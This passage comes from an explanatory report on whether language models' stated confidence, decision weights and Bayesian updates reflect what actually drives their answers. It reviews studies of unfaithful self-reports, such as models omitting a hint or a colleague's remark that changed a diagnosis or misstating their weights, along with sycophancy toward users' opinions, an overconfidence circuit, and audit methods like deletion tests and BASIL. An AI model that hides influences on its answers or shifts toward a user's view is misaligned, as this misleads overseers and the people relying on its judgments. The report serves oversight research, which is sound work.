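| Posterior | 40% | 75% |

The remark multiplied the odds by 27 / 6 = 4.5, enough to change the treatment decision at a threshold of 50%. The second update still looks fine, because every finding is real, the arithmetic is correct, and the residual is zero. Outside data would not easily expose the remark's effect either, because no ratio as much as doubled and published ratios often vary that much.

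Relying on the colleague might be reasonable. If the colleague says "pneumonia" for 90% of patients who have it and 20% of those who don't, the opinion should get a likelihood ratio of 4.5. An honest record would list the opinion as a fourth item. The record above omits it, so the overseer has no reason to ask how reliable the colleague is, or whether the colleague was looking at the same fever and cough.

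The hint experiments suggest that this could happen often, but none of them asked for priors and ratios, so they don't establish how often. A format that requires a ratio for every item in the notes would at least make the model give one for the remark, though it could still write 1, meaning that the remark isn't evidence either way.

### Stated weights and fitted weights

Hints are one-off influences. The second kind of experiment concerns the standing priorities behind many decisions, and models do noticeably better here.

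In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave models priorities that nobody could guess. They invented 100 characters, each with one type of decision to make. Macbeth, for instance, chose between condos that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each attribute, the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and +100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character, without showing the models the weights.

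After the training, each model made 50 new choices for each character. The researchers fitted logistic regressions to these choices and found that the models had largely learned the intended weights (correlations of 0.84 and 0.87). In separate chats, they asked each model how heavily it was weighing each attribute. These reports had a correlation of 0.54 with the fitted weights for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without the training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense can't explain the result. The models also couldn't have inferred their weights by looking back at their choices, which were in other chats.

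A correlation of about 0.5 is substantial, but too low for the stated weights to serve as a good audit record. If the weights roughly follow a bell curve around zero, a correlation of 0.54 implies that the model gets the direction wrong for about one attribute in three, mostly for attributes that matter little. The equivalent error in a Bayesian update would be stating a likelihood ratio above 1 for a finding that lowered the model's estimate. The correlation also doesn't show whether the stated weights are the right size. However, the fitted weights contain some error too, which lowers the correlation.

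Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also raised the correlations for decisions for which the models had never learned artificial weights, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. The highest correlation the researchers cite for people is about 0.80.

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, used models without special training and asked them only which attribute mattered most in their choices. Four models, including GPT-5-mini, chose between two drugs, policies or software products, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes, such as efficacy and safety. The researchers fitted weights for the attributes to 400 problems per theme, and these weights predicted 80.4% of the models' choices on 100 new ones. The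 attribute a model named was the main driver, according to the weights, in 61.0% of cases.

The 61% match includes cases where the fitted weights predict the wrong choice. In those cases, the attribute with the most influence according to the weights favours the option the model rejected, so the model could hardly have named it. Leaving those cases out would raise the match to about 76%. A model can tell which attributes favour its chosen option, and by a rough count, naming one of those at random would be right perhaps 60% of the time. That is a better baseline than the 25% expected from a blind guess among four attributes. The models' reports are therefore more accurate than a random pick from the favourable attributes, but not by much.

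Many of the mismatches occurred when the two largest contributions were similar. The named attribute differed from the driver in 42% of those cases, compared with 11% of cases where one contribution clearly dominated. The models almost never named an irrelevant attribute, such as the thickness of the border on a drug's label. For three of the four models, reasoning first improved the match in every theme. The match got worse for the fourth, Ministral-3-14B, but that comparison used two different versions of the model.

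Models underreport some influences and overstate others. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), an audit of models choosing hotels, the order in which the prompt listed the hotels accounted for 4.1% of the total influence, but at most 0.7% of the models' reasons mentioned it. Brand accounted for 2.0%, yet one model mentioned it in 55% of its reasons. More influential attributes still tended to be mentioned more often, with rank correlations between 0.59 and 0.85. In *Whose Alignment?* (2026), which examined credit decisions, Claude labelled an applicant's status as a foreign worker highly important in 56.8% of cases, although the fitted weights showed that models relied on it less than the lender had in its own past decisions.

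It does no harm for a model to cite brand if the overseer knows that models tend to overstate brand's influence. List order is a bigger problem, because nobody would think to assign it a likelihood ratio.

### Remembering a weight or observing it

A model could report its weights correctly without observing anything about how it decides. When Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to choose as Macbeth would, the training might also have taught it something like "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings", which it could later recall like any other fact. They acknowledge this possibility and say they didn't test whether the models introspect. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) make the same point, though they say the experiment has strong controls against guessing from the prompt.

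Singh and colleagues set two conditions for calling a report introspective. It must depend on something inside the model that no one could work out from the input alone, and the model must represent its own internal state as such, instead of merely being affected by it. They re-examined an experiment in which models predicted labels that researchers had computed from the models' internal activity. A simple classifier that saw only the input did at least as well, so the models' success didn't require any access to that activity. (Experiments inside the model look for traces of self-reports more directly.)

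In Heston and Hwang's experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the exact published points for the Geneva score, then classified most patients differently than the score would. Recall may also explain this result, since the model had presumably learned the score from medical texts. Plunkett's models must have learned their weights in a way that also governed their choices, which makes their reports more useful, whether or not they were introspecting.

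The distinction matters to an overseer when a case is unusual. Suppose a model normally weighs a chest scan at a ratio of 6 but a blurred one at only 1.5. If it reported the ratio from memory, it would still give 6 for the blurred scan. A remembered weight also can't reflect the influence of a colleague's remark that appears in only one patient's notes. This may be why models report standing priorities fairly well and hints badly, but the two kinds of experiment differ in so many other ways that the comparison is only suggestive.

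A model's reports about its current state can reflect the text in front of it rather than the state itself. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave four frontier models an impossible task and had them rate their own strain from 1 to 7 at every step. A tool described as resetting their internal state, but which had no effect on the task, lowered the ratings by 1.17 points on average. Szeider acknowledges that the tool's wording might have changed some internal state that the models then reported correctly. But the ratings fell without any progress on the task.

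### Removing a finding the model cites

An overseer can delete a finding and see how much the model's answer changes, which is more practical than trying to settle whether models introspect.

Matton and colleagues tested this with 30 medical exam questions. A second model removed one piece of information at a time, and the researchers compared the effect on the answers with how often the explanations cited that piece. The correlation was 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models are now old, and the small sample leaves wide margins of error. In one question, a young woman who has collapsed at cheerleading practice insists that she is fat and refuses food. Removing her mental state on arrival affected Claude's answers most, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her blood pressure and pulse, which had less than a quarter of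 the effect.

Freedman and Toni removed attributes from 314 problems where the model's stated reason and the fitted weights disagreed. Deleting the attribute with the largest fitted contribution changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, compared with 36.0% for the attribute the model had named. Some of these changes are probably noise, since models often chose differently when the same problem was repeated in another order. But noise should affect both figures about equally, so the fitted weights were the better guide to what mattered.

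Neither experiment compares the size of the change with a likelihood ratio that the model stated. Such a test would calculate:

measured ratio = odds of the diagnosis with the finding / odds without it

In the clinic case, the model states a ratio of 6 for the positive test and a posterior of 40%. The overseer deletes the result and asks again in a fresh chat. If the model now answers 10%, the measured ratio is 6 and the report was accurate. If it answers 35%, the measured ratio is only about 1.2, so the model hardly used the test result despite stating a ratio of 6. Changing the result from positive to negative, instead of deleting it, should divide the odds by 51, because it replaces a ratio of 6 with one of about 0.12.

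Repeating this for many findings would show whether stated ratios rise with measured ones and whether they are the right size. This would take many queries. If repeated answers vary by about 10 percentage points, as they did for Yamin and colleagues, a single pair of answers is weak evidence, while averaging 25 answers reduces the error to about 2 points.

Deleting one finding at a time can understate how much a model uses overlapping findings. The two findings that each have a ratio of 6 alone have a ratio of only 7.2 together, so deleting either one divides the odds by just 1.2. A model that handled the overlap perfectly would therefore seem to be ignoring both. Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) show in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* that this is a serious limitation. They tested every combination of eight findings per case on five small open models. Deleting one finding at a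 time captured only 18% of the strength of the most important effects, and missed all 11 that medical reviewers had judged invalid, such as a lack of recent travel counting in favour of a nerve disorder. An overseer should therefore ask for each ratio given the other findings, and delete related findings together as well as separately.

Deleting text can also change an answer for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, found that reordering the early findings changed 29% to 53% of final diagnoses, depending on the model. Deleting an irrelevant sentence of similar length would show how much the answer changes by chance. Conversely, a model may recognise a published case and give the same diagnosis with almost all the evidence deleted. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, consider deletion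 tests unreliable for language models partly because of such background knowledge.

The test can also miss an influence that the model didn't cite. In the pneumonia example, the colleague's remark inflates the likelihood ratios, so the model could pass the test on all three findings. As long as the remark stayed in the notes, deleting the crackles would divide the odds by 3.6. The overseer therefore also has to delete information the model didn't cite.

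Luo and colleagues turn this into a routine. A second model lists the pieces of information in the question and removes every one that the first model's explanation doesn't cite as an influence. The first model then answers the shortened question in a fresh chat, and the overseer uses that answer. For the pneumonia patient, the routine would remove the remark, and the estimate should return to about 40%. On questions where a hint had changed the answer, the routine raised the correlation between what influenced the models and what they cited from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B, and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma-4-12B. Nobody has to know in advance what the hidden influence is. But if the first model used a relevant finding and didn't mention it, the routine removes that finding too, and the second answer may be worse than the first.

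## Experiments inside the model on where stated confidence comes from

A stated confidence of "85%" may reflect something the model worked out while answering, or the model may produce a plausible figure only when asked. Comparing stated numbers with the model's answers and decisions can't show which happened. Researchers can test this more directly by reading and changing the model's internal activity, but so far they have mostly studied confidence in a finished answer, not priors or likelihood ratios.

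### Reading and changing internal activity

A language model passes each token of a text through a stack of layers (62 in Google's Gemma 3 27B). At every layer, each token has a long list of numbers, called its activity, that carries information forward. A token's activity can depend on the activity of earlier tokens but not later ones.

Suppose researchers suspect that the activity at one token carries the model's confidence. They have four main ways to check:

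- To build a linear probe, they fit a formula that predicts the stated confidence from a weighted sum of the activity. If it predicts well, the information is present, but the model may not use it.
- In activation steering, they take the average activity for high-confidence answers, subtract the average for low-confidence ones, and add the difference to the activity on a new question. If the stated confidence rises, it depends on that direction.
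- In ablation, they replace the activity with an average over many questions, which removes whatever was specific to this one. If this disrupts the rating, the model needed the activity.
- In patching, they damage the input, for example by blanking out the answer, and then restore the original activity at a single token. If the rating recovers, that token carried enough information to bring it back.

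Researchers who use probes and steering usually assume that confidence lies along a straight line in the model's internal activity. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found that some models' estimates of unknown quantities lie on curved surfaces instead, so a straight line may only approximate them.

### Confidence stored just after the answer

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested when Gemma 3 27B forms the confidence it states. The model answered trivia questions, usually in a few words, and got 77% right. The researchers then gave it each question again with its own answer, followed by a line break and a request to choose, without any reasoning, one of ten phrases for its confidence.

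The line break is the most informative place to look. It comes after the answer but before the request for confidence, so its activity can't depend on that request. If the model worked out its confidence only when asked, there should be no stored confidence at the line break to change.

Steering at the line break clearly raised or lowered the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon, just before the rating, worked best in layers 30 to 35. The model therefore seems to form its confidence at the line break and retrieve it later. Steering at the token right after the line break had no effect, so it is unlikely that just any disturbance in that part of the text would change the rating in the same way.

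For the patching test, the researchers blanked out the answer, and the model's ratings fell to the lowest phrase. They then restored the activity at one token and calculated:

recovery = (rating after restoring − damaged rating) / (original rating − damaged rating)

Restoring the line break recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, compared with −1.4% for the next token. If a rating had fallen from 85% to 5%, recovering 24.3% of that loss would raise it to about 24%. Ablating the line break only partly disrupted the ratings.

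These results leave open the possibility that the line break stores the answer itself, from which the model later computes its confidence. To test this, the researchers took the line break's activity from a question the model answered with low confidence and inserted it into one it answered with high confidence, leaving the text unchanged. This lowered the model's confidence, and the reverse swap raised it.

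Inserting activity from an unrelated question could disrupt a model in many ways, so as a control the researchers also swapped activity between pairs of high-confidence questions and between pairs of low-confidence ones, using the same 400 recipients at each level. They matched the questions and answers by length. Swaps between confidence levels moved the ratings in the expected direction by more than same-level swaps did, and swaps at the next token had no such effect. This is strong evidence that the line break carries confidence and not just the content of the answer.

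The researchers also blocked some tokens from reading others. When no later token could read the answer, 70% of the ratings changed. When only the line break could still read it, 40% changed, so the line break passes on much, but not all, of the information. Blocking the final colon from reading the question and answer changed only about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking an irrelevant token. The model apparently doesn't re-evaluate the answer when it writes the rating.

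Stated confidence also reflects more than token probabilities. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and the activity at the line break explained another 38%. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question, separately from the process that produced the answer. Steering, patching and ablation at the last token before the answer had no effect on the rating, which supports this conclusion.

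The main findings held for a numerical scale, for mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and for the smaller model Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers also tested Magistral Small, a reasoning model, on trivia questions. Patching and swapping at the line break still worked, but ablating it had no effect, probably because information about confidence was spread through the written reasoning. A single storage place may therefore matter less when a model writes at length.

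### Confidence and declining to answer

Kumaran also led a companion study, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, which tests whether models use their confidence to decide when not to answer. Four models answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They were then given the same questions with a fifth option, to decline.

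GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on the ones it answered was 69.1%, up from 63.7% when it had to answer everything. The probability it had given its chosen option in the first round predicted these decisions far better than question difficulty did. At about 77% confidence, it was equally likely to answer or decline.

To test for a causal link, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B towards lower or higher confidence. The model declined 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% at the low-confidence extreme to 53.7% at the high-confidence extreme, as one would expect if the model was attempting questions it would otherwise have skipped.

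The researchers attribute 67% of the effect to changes in confidence and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. This division calls for some caution because they measured confidence partly by the token probability of the decline option, and the model declines when that option is the most probable. A shift in this probability is therefore almost the same as a shift in the decision. They also built the steering direction from questions on which the model strongly or weakly preferred answering to declining, so the direction may contain some willingness to answer as well as confidence. The experiment shows that an internal signal controls declining, but it doesn't cleanly separate the signal from the decision. It also doesn't show that steering the source of *stated* confidence would have the same effect.

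The evidence on stated confidence is correlational. Stated confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Given one right and one wrong answer, it was higher for the right one only 53% to 60% of the time, compared with 63% to 75% for token probabilities. Surprisingly, it still helped predict which questions each of the four models would decline, even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities. For Gemma, it was the better predictor. The models had stated their confidence in a separate step, before they had the option to decline, so they couldn't have adjusted it to fit the decision.

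A model's stated confidence can therefore help predict what the model will do even when it is nearly useless for judging whether the model is right. An overseer who tests only calibration would miss this predictive value.

Both measures also left out much of the information in the model's internal activity. Probes on Gemma's activity just before its answer explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in the token-based measure. Neither measure improved predictions of the other once this activity was taken into account. Adding the activity to both measures improved predictions of which questions the model would decline. This is one explanation for why, in Yamin and colleagues' experiments, decisions contained information that the stated probabilities lacked.

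In this study, the model's activity before the answer contained a good deal of information about its stated confidence, whereas in the trivia experiment, changing that activity did not affect stated confidence. This is probably because a multiple-choice prompt contains the possible answers, so the model can evaluate them before it chooses, while a trivia question gives it nothing to evaluate until it has written something.

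In a final round, the models were told to decline to answer whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold. They followed this instruction only loosely. When GPT-4o was 80% confident, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but at a threshold of 46% it was as likely to decline as to answer. With the prompt used for GPT-4o, Gemma almost never declined until the threshold passed 80%, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that worked best. An overseer who sets a threshold should check that the model applies it.

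### A circuit that inflates confidence

A confidence rating can come from an internal signal and still be far too high. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that inflate these ratings. They studied two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which answered factual questions and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99.

The researchers took wrong answers that the model was confident about and replaced them with the correct ones, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. They kept the cases in which this sharply lowered the model's confidence and traced which connections between parts of the model accounted for the drop. Each model has more than 500,000 such connections, but the 3,000 most important were enough to reproduce most of the effect. Removing those 3,000 eliminated 74% to 79% of the model's preference for high ratings over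 low ones. The components that mattered were mostly in the middle and later layers and were largely the same across different sets of questions.

A control on Qwen2.5-3B shows what this circuit responds to. The model had wrongly answered "architect" when asked for the occupation of Henry Feilden, a politician. The researchers measured how far each of four kinds of replacement moved the model from high ratings towards low ones.

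| Replacement for the model's wrong answer | Example | Change in preference for high ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | politician | −8.50 |
| Correct answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 |

Confidence fell by about the same amount whether the new answer was right, wrong or absurd. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the circuit makes the model confident in its answer whether or not the answer is true.

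This may be a less serious problem than it seems. If the model was confident that Feilden was an architect, it should give every other answer a low probability, including the correct one. The researchers selected cases in which the model was confidently wrong, so this pattern would appear even if the circuit accurately reflected the model's beliefs. The control does show that the circuit can't detect when those beliefs are false.

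The researchers then intervened on the ten most important components by subtracting the direction that separated inflated confidence from lower confidence. The table shows the expected calibration error for the best steering strength they tried. The last column shows results for Platt scaling, where the researchers reported them. This ordinary method fits a curve to past ratings and outcomes without changing the model.

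| Model and questions | Before | After steering | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, PopQA (trivia) | 0.570 | 0.020 | 0.008 |
| Llama, NQOpen (search queries) | 0.507 | 0.088 | 0.036 |
| Llama, MMLU (exam questions) | 0.171 | 0.074 | 0.026 |
| Qwen, PopQA | 0.492 | 0.111 | – |
| Qwen, NQOpen | 0.551 | 0.103 | 0.016 |
| Qwen, MMLU | 0.281 | 0.188 | – |

Steering greatly reduced the error on the trivia and search questions but helped less on the exam questions. In a larger Qwen model, with 7 billion parameters, it also reduced the error on PopQA from 0.647 to 0.068. Platt scaling did better in every comparison, and Zhao and colleagues don't claim to beat it. Their result matters mainly as evidence that these components cause much of the overconfidence.

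Stronger steering wasn't always better. For Llama on PopQA, raising the strength from 0.5 to 0.6 cut the calibration error from 0.063 to 0.020 but worsened the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. The average rating moved closer to the average accuracy, but the ratings probably became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Zhao and colleagues' findings are compatible with those of Kumaran and colleagues. A model could compute a useful assessment of its answer at the line break, and later layers could then raise the rating by roughly the same amount for every question. Both teams found their mechanism in Qwen 2.5 7B, but neither tested whether the two mechanisms work together.

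### Confidence during long reasoning

These experiments mostly used short answers without written reasoning. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) studied three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters on mathematics, science and general knowledge. These models often reach an answer, write "Wait" and start checking. In 84% to 89% of responses, they proposed the same answer about five to nine times and never proposed a different one.

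The researchers interrupted the reasoning after each proposal and had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They used the ratings to find a direction in the model's activity that separated high confidence from low. Adding this direction just after a proposal lowered the probability of a word such as "Wait" by 22 to 34 percentage points, and subtracting it raised the probability by 36 to 42 points. Adding it continuously from the middle of the reasoning shortened the reasoning by about four proposals and 1,300 tokens on average, with little loss of accuracy.

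So the source of a model's stated confidence also seems to affect whether it keeps checking. But a direction built from the difference between stopping and checking again controlled checking just as well and hardly changed the ratings. The ratings also only weakly predicted whether the model stopped. The correlation was 0.15, although it couldn't have exceeded about 0.59 because so few proposals were final. An overseer who saw a rating of 8 out of 9 in the middle of the reasoning could not safely conclude that the model was about to commit to an answer.

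Once a model has written a confidence rating, that rating may affect what it writes next. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026), models rated each step of their reasoning and their reasoning up to that point, and the researchers replaced both ratings with other figures, for example 95% or 10%. The models responded to the substituted figures but were poor at monitoring their own reasoning as they went.

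### Do reports and decisions share a source?

A likelihood ratio states how much a piece of evidence counts, so experiments on how much weight models say they give each factor in a decision are closer to stated updates than experiments on confidence are. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) examined the internals of models trained, as in Plunkett and colleagues' experiment, to make choices for invented characters with hidden preferences. They investigated whether a correct report comes from the same internal source as the decisions it describes.

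They trained Qwen3-32B on choices for 100 characters, never on reports, and compared two stages of the training.

| Stage of training | Correlation between choices and intended weights | Correlation between reported weights and choices |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Step 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At the first stage, the model had already learned to choose well but could hardly describe how it was choosing. Its reports became accurate later, without any training on reporting. Good decisions are therefore not evidence that a model can report what drives them. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about equally well, but their reports never became accurate.

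The researchers then removed the trained changes layer by layer. In the model that reported accurately, the learned preferences had moved five or six layers earlier. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the parts of the model that put information into words can use preferences only if they are available early enough. To test this, they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in a 14-billion-parameter model that had failed to report accurately. Its reports became markedly more accurate.

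Next, they tested whether they could recognise accurate reporters without reading the reports. They trained 32 pairs of models, each pair on one new character. In each pair, one model started from the inaccurate reporter and the other from the accurate one. For each model, they estimated how much every trained component contributed to its decisions and to its reports, then measured the similarity between the two patterns, where 1 would mean identical and 0 unrelated.

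The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. In the accurate reporters, the contributions to both tasks peaked at layer 38. In the inaccurate ones, reports drew mostly on layer 38, but decisions drew mostly on layer 49. To check causation, the researchers switched on only the components that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the other task's behaviour returned. The inaccurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times as many components as the accurate ones to recover the same share.

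An overseer can't yet use this to test a particular model. The accurate reporters' scores varied so much that, if they roughly follow a bell curve, about one in six would score below the average inaccurate reporter. Atkinson and colleagues treat high similarity as good evidence that a report is faithful, but low similarity as only weak evidence that it isn't. All the accurate reporters in the paired test also came from the same later stage of training, so other differences between the two stages could have contributed to the gap. The task was also simple, with five numerical attributes and fixed weights.

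### Priors and likelihood ratios

No one appears to have traced a stated prior or likelihood ratio to its cause inside the model. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats steering as a change to the model's prior and examples in the prompt as evidence that the model weighs by its likelihood. But it infers these quantities from the model's behaviour and doesn't compare them with numbers the model states.

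The closest work concerns how firmly a model holds a probability. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) used coin flips to study this in *Same Answer, Different Future*. New evidence should move a probability less when more evidence already supports it. For example, someone with no prior opinion about a coin should give the next flip a 50% chance of heads after seeing 4 heads in 8 flips, and also after seeing 32 in 64. If the next 16 flips include 12 heads, the first prediction should rise to 65% but the second only to 55%.

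The same distinction applies to a clinic's base rate. Ten new patients should hardly change a figure of 10% if it comes from 2,000 records but should change it noticeably if it comes from 20, and a reader can't tell from "prior 10%" how many records it is based on.

The researchers first tried to install a belief by steering. They took the difference between the model's internal activity on records with 75% heads and on records with 25% heads, then added it to the model's activity, and the prediction changed as intended. In two models with 8 billion parameters, however, at most 12% of the change remained in one and 24% in the other after 16 new flips, while a belief based on a real record kept 42% or 43% of its effect. Unrelated text of the same length didn't remove the installed belief. In a third model, Qwen3.8-27B, the installed belief lasted about as well as one based on a real record.

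They then tried to make a belief firmer without changing the probability, by adding the difference between records of 64 flips and records of 8. This failed. In Qwen3.8-27B, a genuine record of 64 flips was worth about 21 new flips, but the steered belief only 2 or 3. Li, Wu and colleagues propose that models work out the strength of their evidence from the text each time instead of keeping an internal count. If so, researchers may find no stored quantity behind some stated priors, at least when the evidence is in the prompt.

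Written reasoning changed the results considerably. When nine models answered directly, 64 old flips counted as much as 20 to 53 new ones if they were given as a list, and as much as 9 to 151 if they were given as a summary such as "32 heads and 32 tails". When three of the models reasoned first, they wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. The old flips then counted as much as 58 to 67 new ones in either form, close to the correct 64. If a model miscounted, its answer followed the wrong count.

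This suggests that the written numbers determined the answer, which is encouraging for stated updates. But the result may not carry over to judgments about patients, because a model can easily form an opinion about a patient before it writes a prior. It can hardly combine 80 coin flips accurately without counting them.

### Why an internal source may not explain the answer

Suppose researchers ran tests like Kumaran and colleagues' on the pneumonia case, in which a colleague's remark in the patient's notes raised the model's estimate from 40% to 75%. They might well find an internal signal for the 75%, and changing it might change both the stated number and the treatment decision. The model would then be reporting its estimate accurately, but researchers couldn't tell from the number or the signal that the remark had raised the estimate.

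Different priors and likelihood ratios can also produce the same posterior, so a signal inside the model for a posterior of 40% might look the same whichever pair led to it.

The timing of a signal about the model's own answer also matters. In the trivia experiment, the model formed its confidence from an answer it had already written, so that confidence can't have been the reason for the answer. Kumaran and colleagues also cite evidence that models become more confident in an answer simply because they chose it.

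Researchers could adapt swapping to test a stated likelihood ratio. They would take one case in which the model gives a chest scan a ratio of 6 and another in which it gives a blurred scan a ratio of 1.5, then move the activity at the end of the scan's description from the second case into the first. Swaps between cases with equal ratios would serve as a control. With a prior of 10%, the posterior should fall from 40% to about 14%. If the stated ratio and the posterior both fell, even when the model gave them in separate chats, they would probably share a source. If only the stated ratio fell, the model's posterior would not depend on the ratio it reports.

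## Using stated updates to audit a model

An overseer can learn something from a model's stated probabilities without knowing what happens inside the model. The clearest working example is *BASIL*, by Atwell and colleagues, which uses stated probabilities to measure how far a user's opinion moves a model's answer. The method works even for questions with no agreed right answer.

### Separating sycophancy from a response to evidence

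The usual test for sycophancy is to add the user's opinion to a question and see whether the model's answer changes. But an opinion can be evidence, as the colleague's may have been in the pneumonia case, and the test doesn't distinguish a sensible response to that evidence from flattery.

Atwell and colleagues therefore asked for the posterior three times, with the same evidence each time. The first prompt contained no opinion. The second added that a third party, with a common first name, believed the outcome would happen. In the third, the user believed it. They then calculated:

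user effect = log(odds with the user's opinion) − log(odds with the third party's opinion)

Suppose a model assigns a claim a probability of 40% when the prompt gives no opinion, 50% when it includes "Emma believes" and 70% when it includes "I believe" instead. Emma's opinion multiplies the odds by 1.5, which may be reasonable. The same opinion from the user multiplies them by 3.5, or 2.3 times as much, although nothing in the prompt suggests that the user knows more than Emma.

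In real use, the user may well know more than a third party. Someone taking part in a negotiation has better information about it than a stranger does. An overseer could reduce this problem by giving the user and the third party the same credentials. The third-party prompt also isn't perfectly neutral, because a user who quotes only one side may seem to agree with it.

The researchers used three tasks: predicting how a half-finished conversation would end, judging whether an action in a short story was moral, and judging whether an action would be acceptable in a particular country. The table converts their average results into multiples of the odds, assuming they used natural logarithms.

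| Model | Effect of a third party's opinion | Further effect when the opinion is the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | × 0.96 | × 3.20 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | × 0.92 | × 1.87 |
| Mistral 7B | × 1.30 | × 1.42 |
| Phi-4 14B | × 1.20 | × 1.22 |
| GPT-4o-mini | × 1.38 | × 1.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | × 1.09 | × 1.07 |

All the user effects were statistically significant, but they varied widely in size. Starting from 50%, the user's opinion would move the smallest Llama model to 76% and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 52%. The GPT-4o-mini results show why the third-party prompt is useful. The user's opinion multiplied the model's odds by about 1.5, all of which would count as sycophancy under the usual test, but most of that change also occurred when the opinion was someone else's.

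The way of asking mattered here too. When the researchers asked each question five times with some randomness, the smallest model's user effect fell from 3.20 to 1.42. They tested no frontier models, which may behave differently.

### When sycophancy hides another error

Atwell and colleagues also compared each stated posterior with the one Bayes' rule gives from the model's own prior and likelihoods. Before anyone expressed an opinion, the typical gap ranged from 20 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini to 45 for Mistral 7B.

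A user's opinion can make this gap smaller. Suppose a model's stated prior and likelihood ratio imply a 40% chance that a patient is sick, but the model updates too little and gives 25%. The user then mentions suspecting that the patient is sick, and the model gives 38%. An overseer who checks only the arithmetic will approve this answer because it is close to 40%. But the model still updated too little on the evidence, and its shift toward the user's opinion hid that error. It would still give 25% to a user with no opinion.

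This happened often in the experiment. For GPT-4o-mini, the user's opinion added 9.7 points to the typical gap in cases where the model had already gone too far, and removed 10.4 points where it hadn't gone far enough. Over all its answers, the gap shrank by only 1.2 points. The directions mostly follow from arithmetic, because the researchers had selected cases in which the opinion raised the estimate. The sizes are more informative because they show how large the opposing changes behind a small overall change can be.

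This second measure calculates the correct posterior from the evidence alone, which gives the user's opinion a likelihood ratio of 1. A model that updates sensibly on a well-informed user's opinion will therefore appear to make an error. An overseer could fix this by also asking the model for the opinion's likelihood ratio.

### Correcting the numbers or training the model

If an overseer knows how often a model's priors come true, it is tempting to correct them and leave the rest alone. Suppose a model in the clinic case states a prior of 50% and a posterior of 86%. Changing only the prior to 10% produces a record that jumps from 10% to 86%, which requires a likelihood ratio of 54. Atwell and colleagues found that correcting only the priors did make the models' numbers less coherent. They then corrected the posterior as well:

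corrected posterior odds = stated posterior odds × (corrected prior odds / stated prior odds)

In the clinic case, this gives the right answer of 40%. Across the experiment, it reduced the average gap between the stated and Bayesian posteriors.

However, the formula corrects a bad starting point but not bad updating, because it leaves the implied likelihood ratio unchanged. The residual in log odds is therefore as large as before. The gap shrank only because the researchers measured it in percentage points, and the same difference in log odds spans fewer points near 0 or 100%. The correction also left the user effects almost unchanged.

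The researchers also used two methods to train the smallest Llama model to update better. For BayesSFT, they picked the 200 examples per task in which the model's posterior best matched its own prior and likelihoods, then trained it to give those posteriors under all three conditions. For BayesDPO, they trained it to prefer the more Bayesian posterior in each pair of candidates. Neither method requires knowing what really happened, and both significantly reduced the gap.

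The effect on sycophancy is less clear. BayesSFT cut the further effect of the user's opinion from 3.20 to 1.13, but the third party's opinion, which had hardly mattered before, now nearly doubled the odds. The model had mostly stopped favouring users over other people, but it was still easily swayed. When the researchers asked each question five times, BayesSFT increased the total effect of the user's opinion from 1.66 to 2.17. BayesDPO reduced it to 1.41, and also reduced it when they asked only once. Both methods reward the same answer whether or not someone has expressed an opinion, so they could teach a model to ignore everyone's opinion, including experts'. The researchers trained only one very small model, so it is too early to recommend either method.

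### Do people catch more errors when they see the steps?

A program can do the calculations in *BASIL*, but often a person has to read the model's answer and decide whether to trust it. No trial appears to have tested whether people catch more errors when they see a full stated update, with a prior, likelihood ratios and a posterior. Researchers have tested numerical confidence and written reasoning separately.

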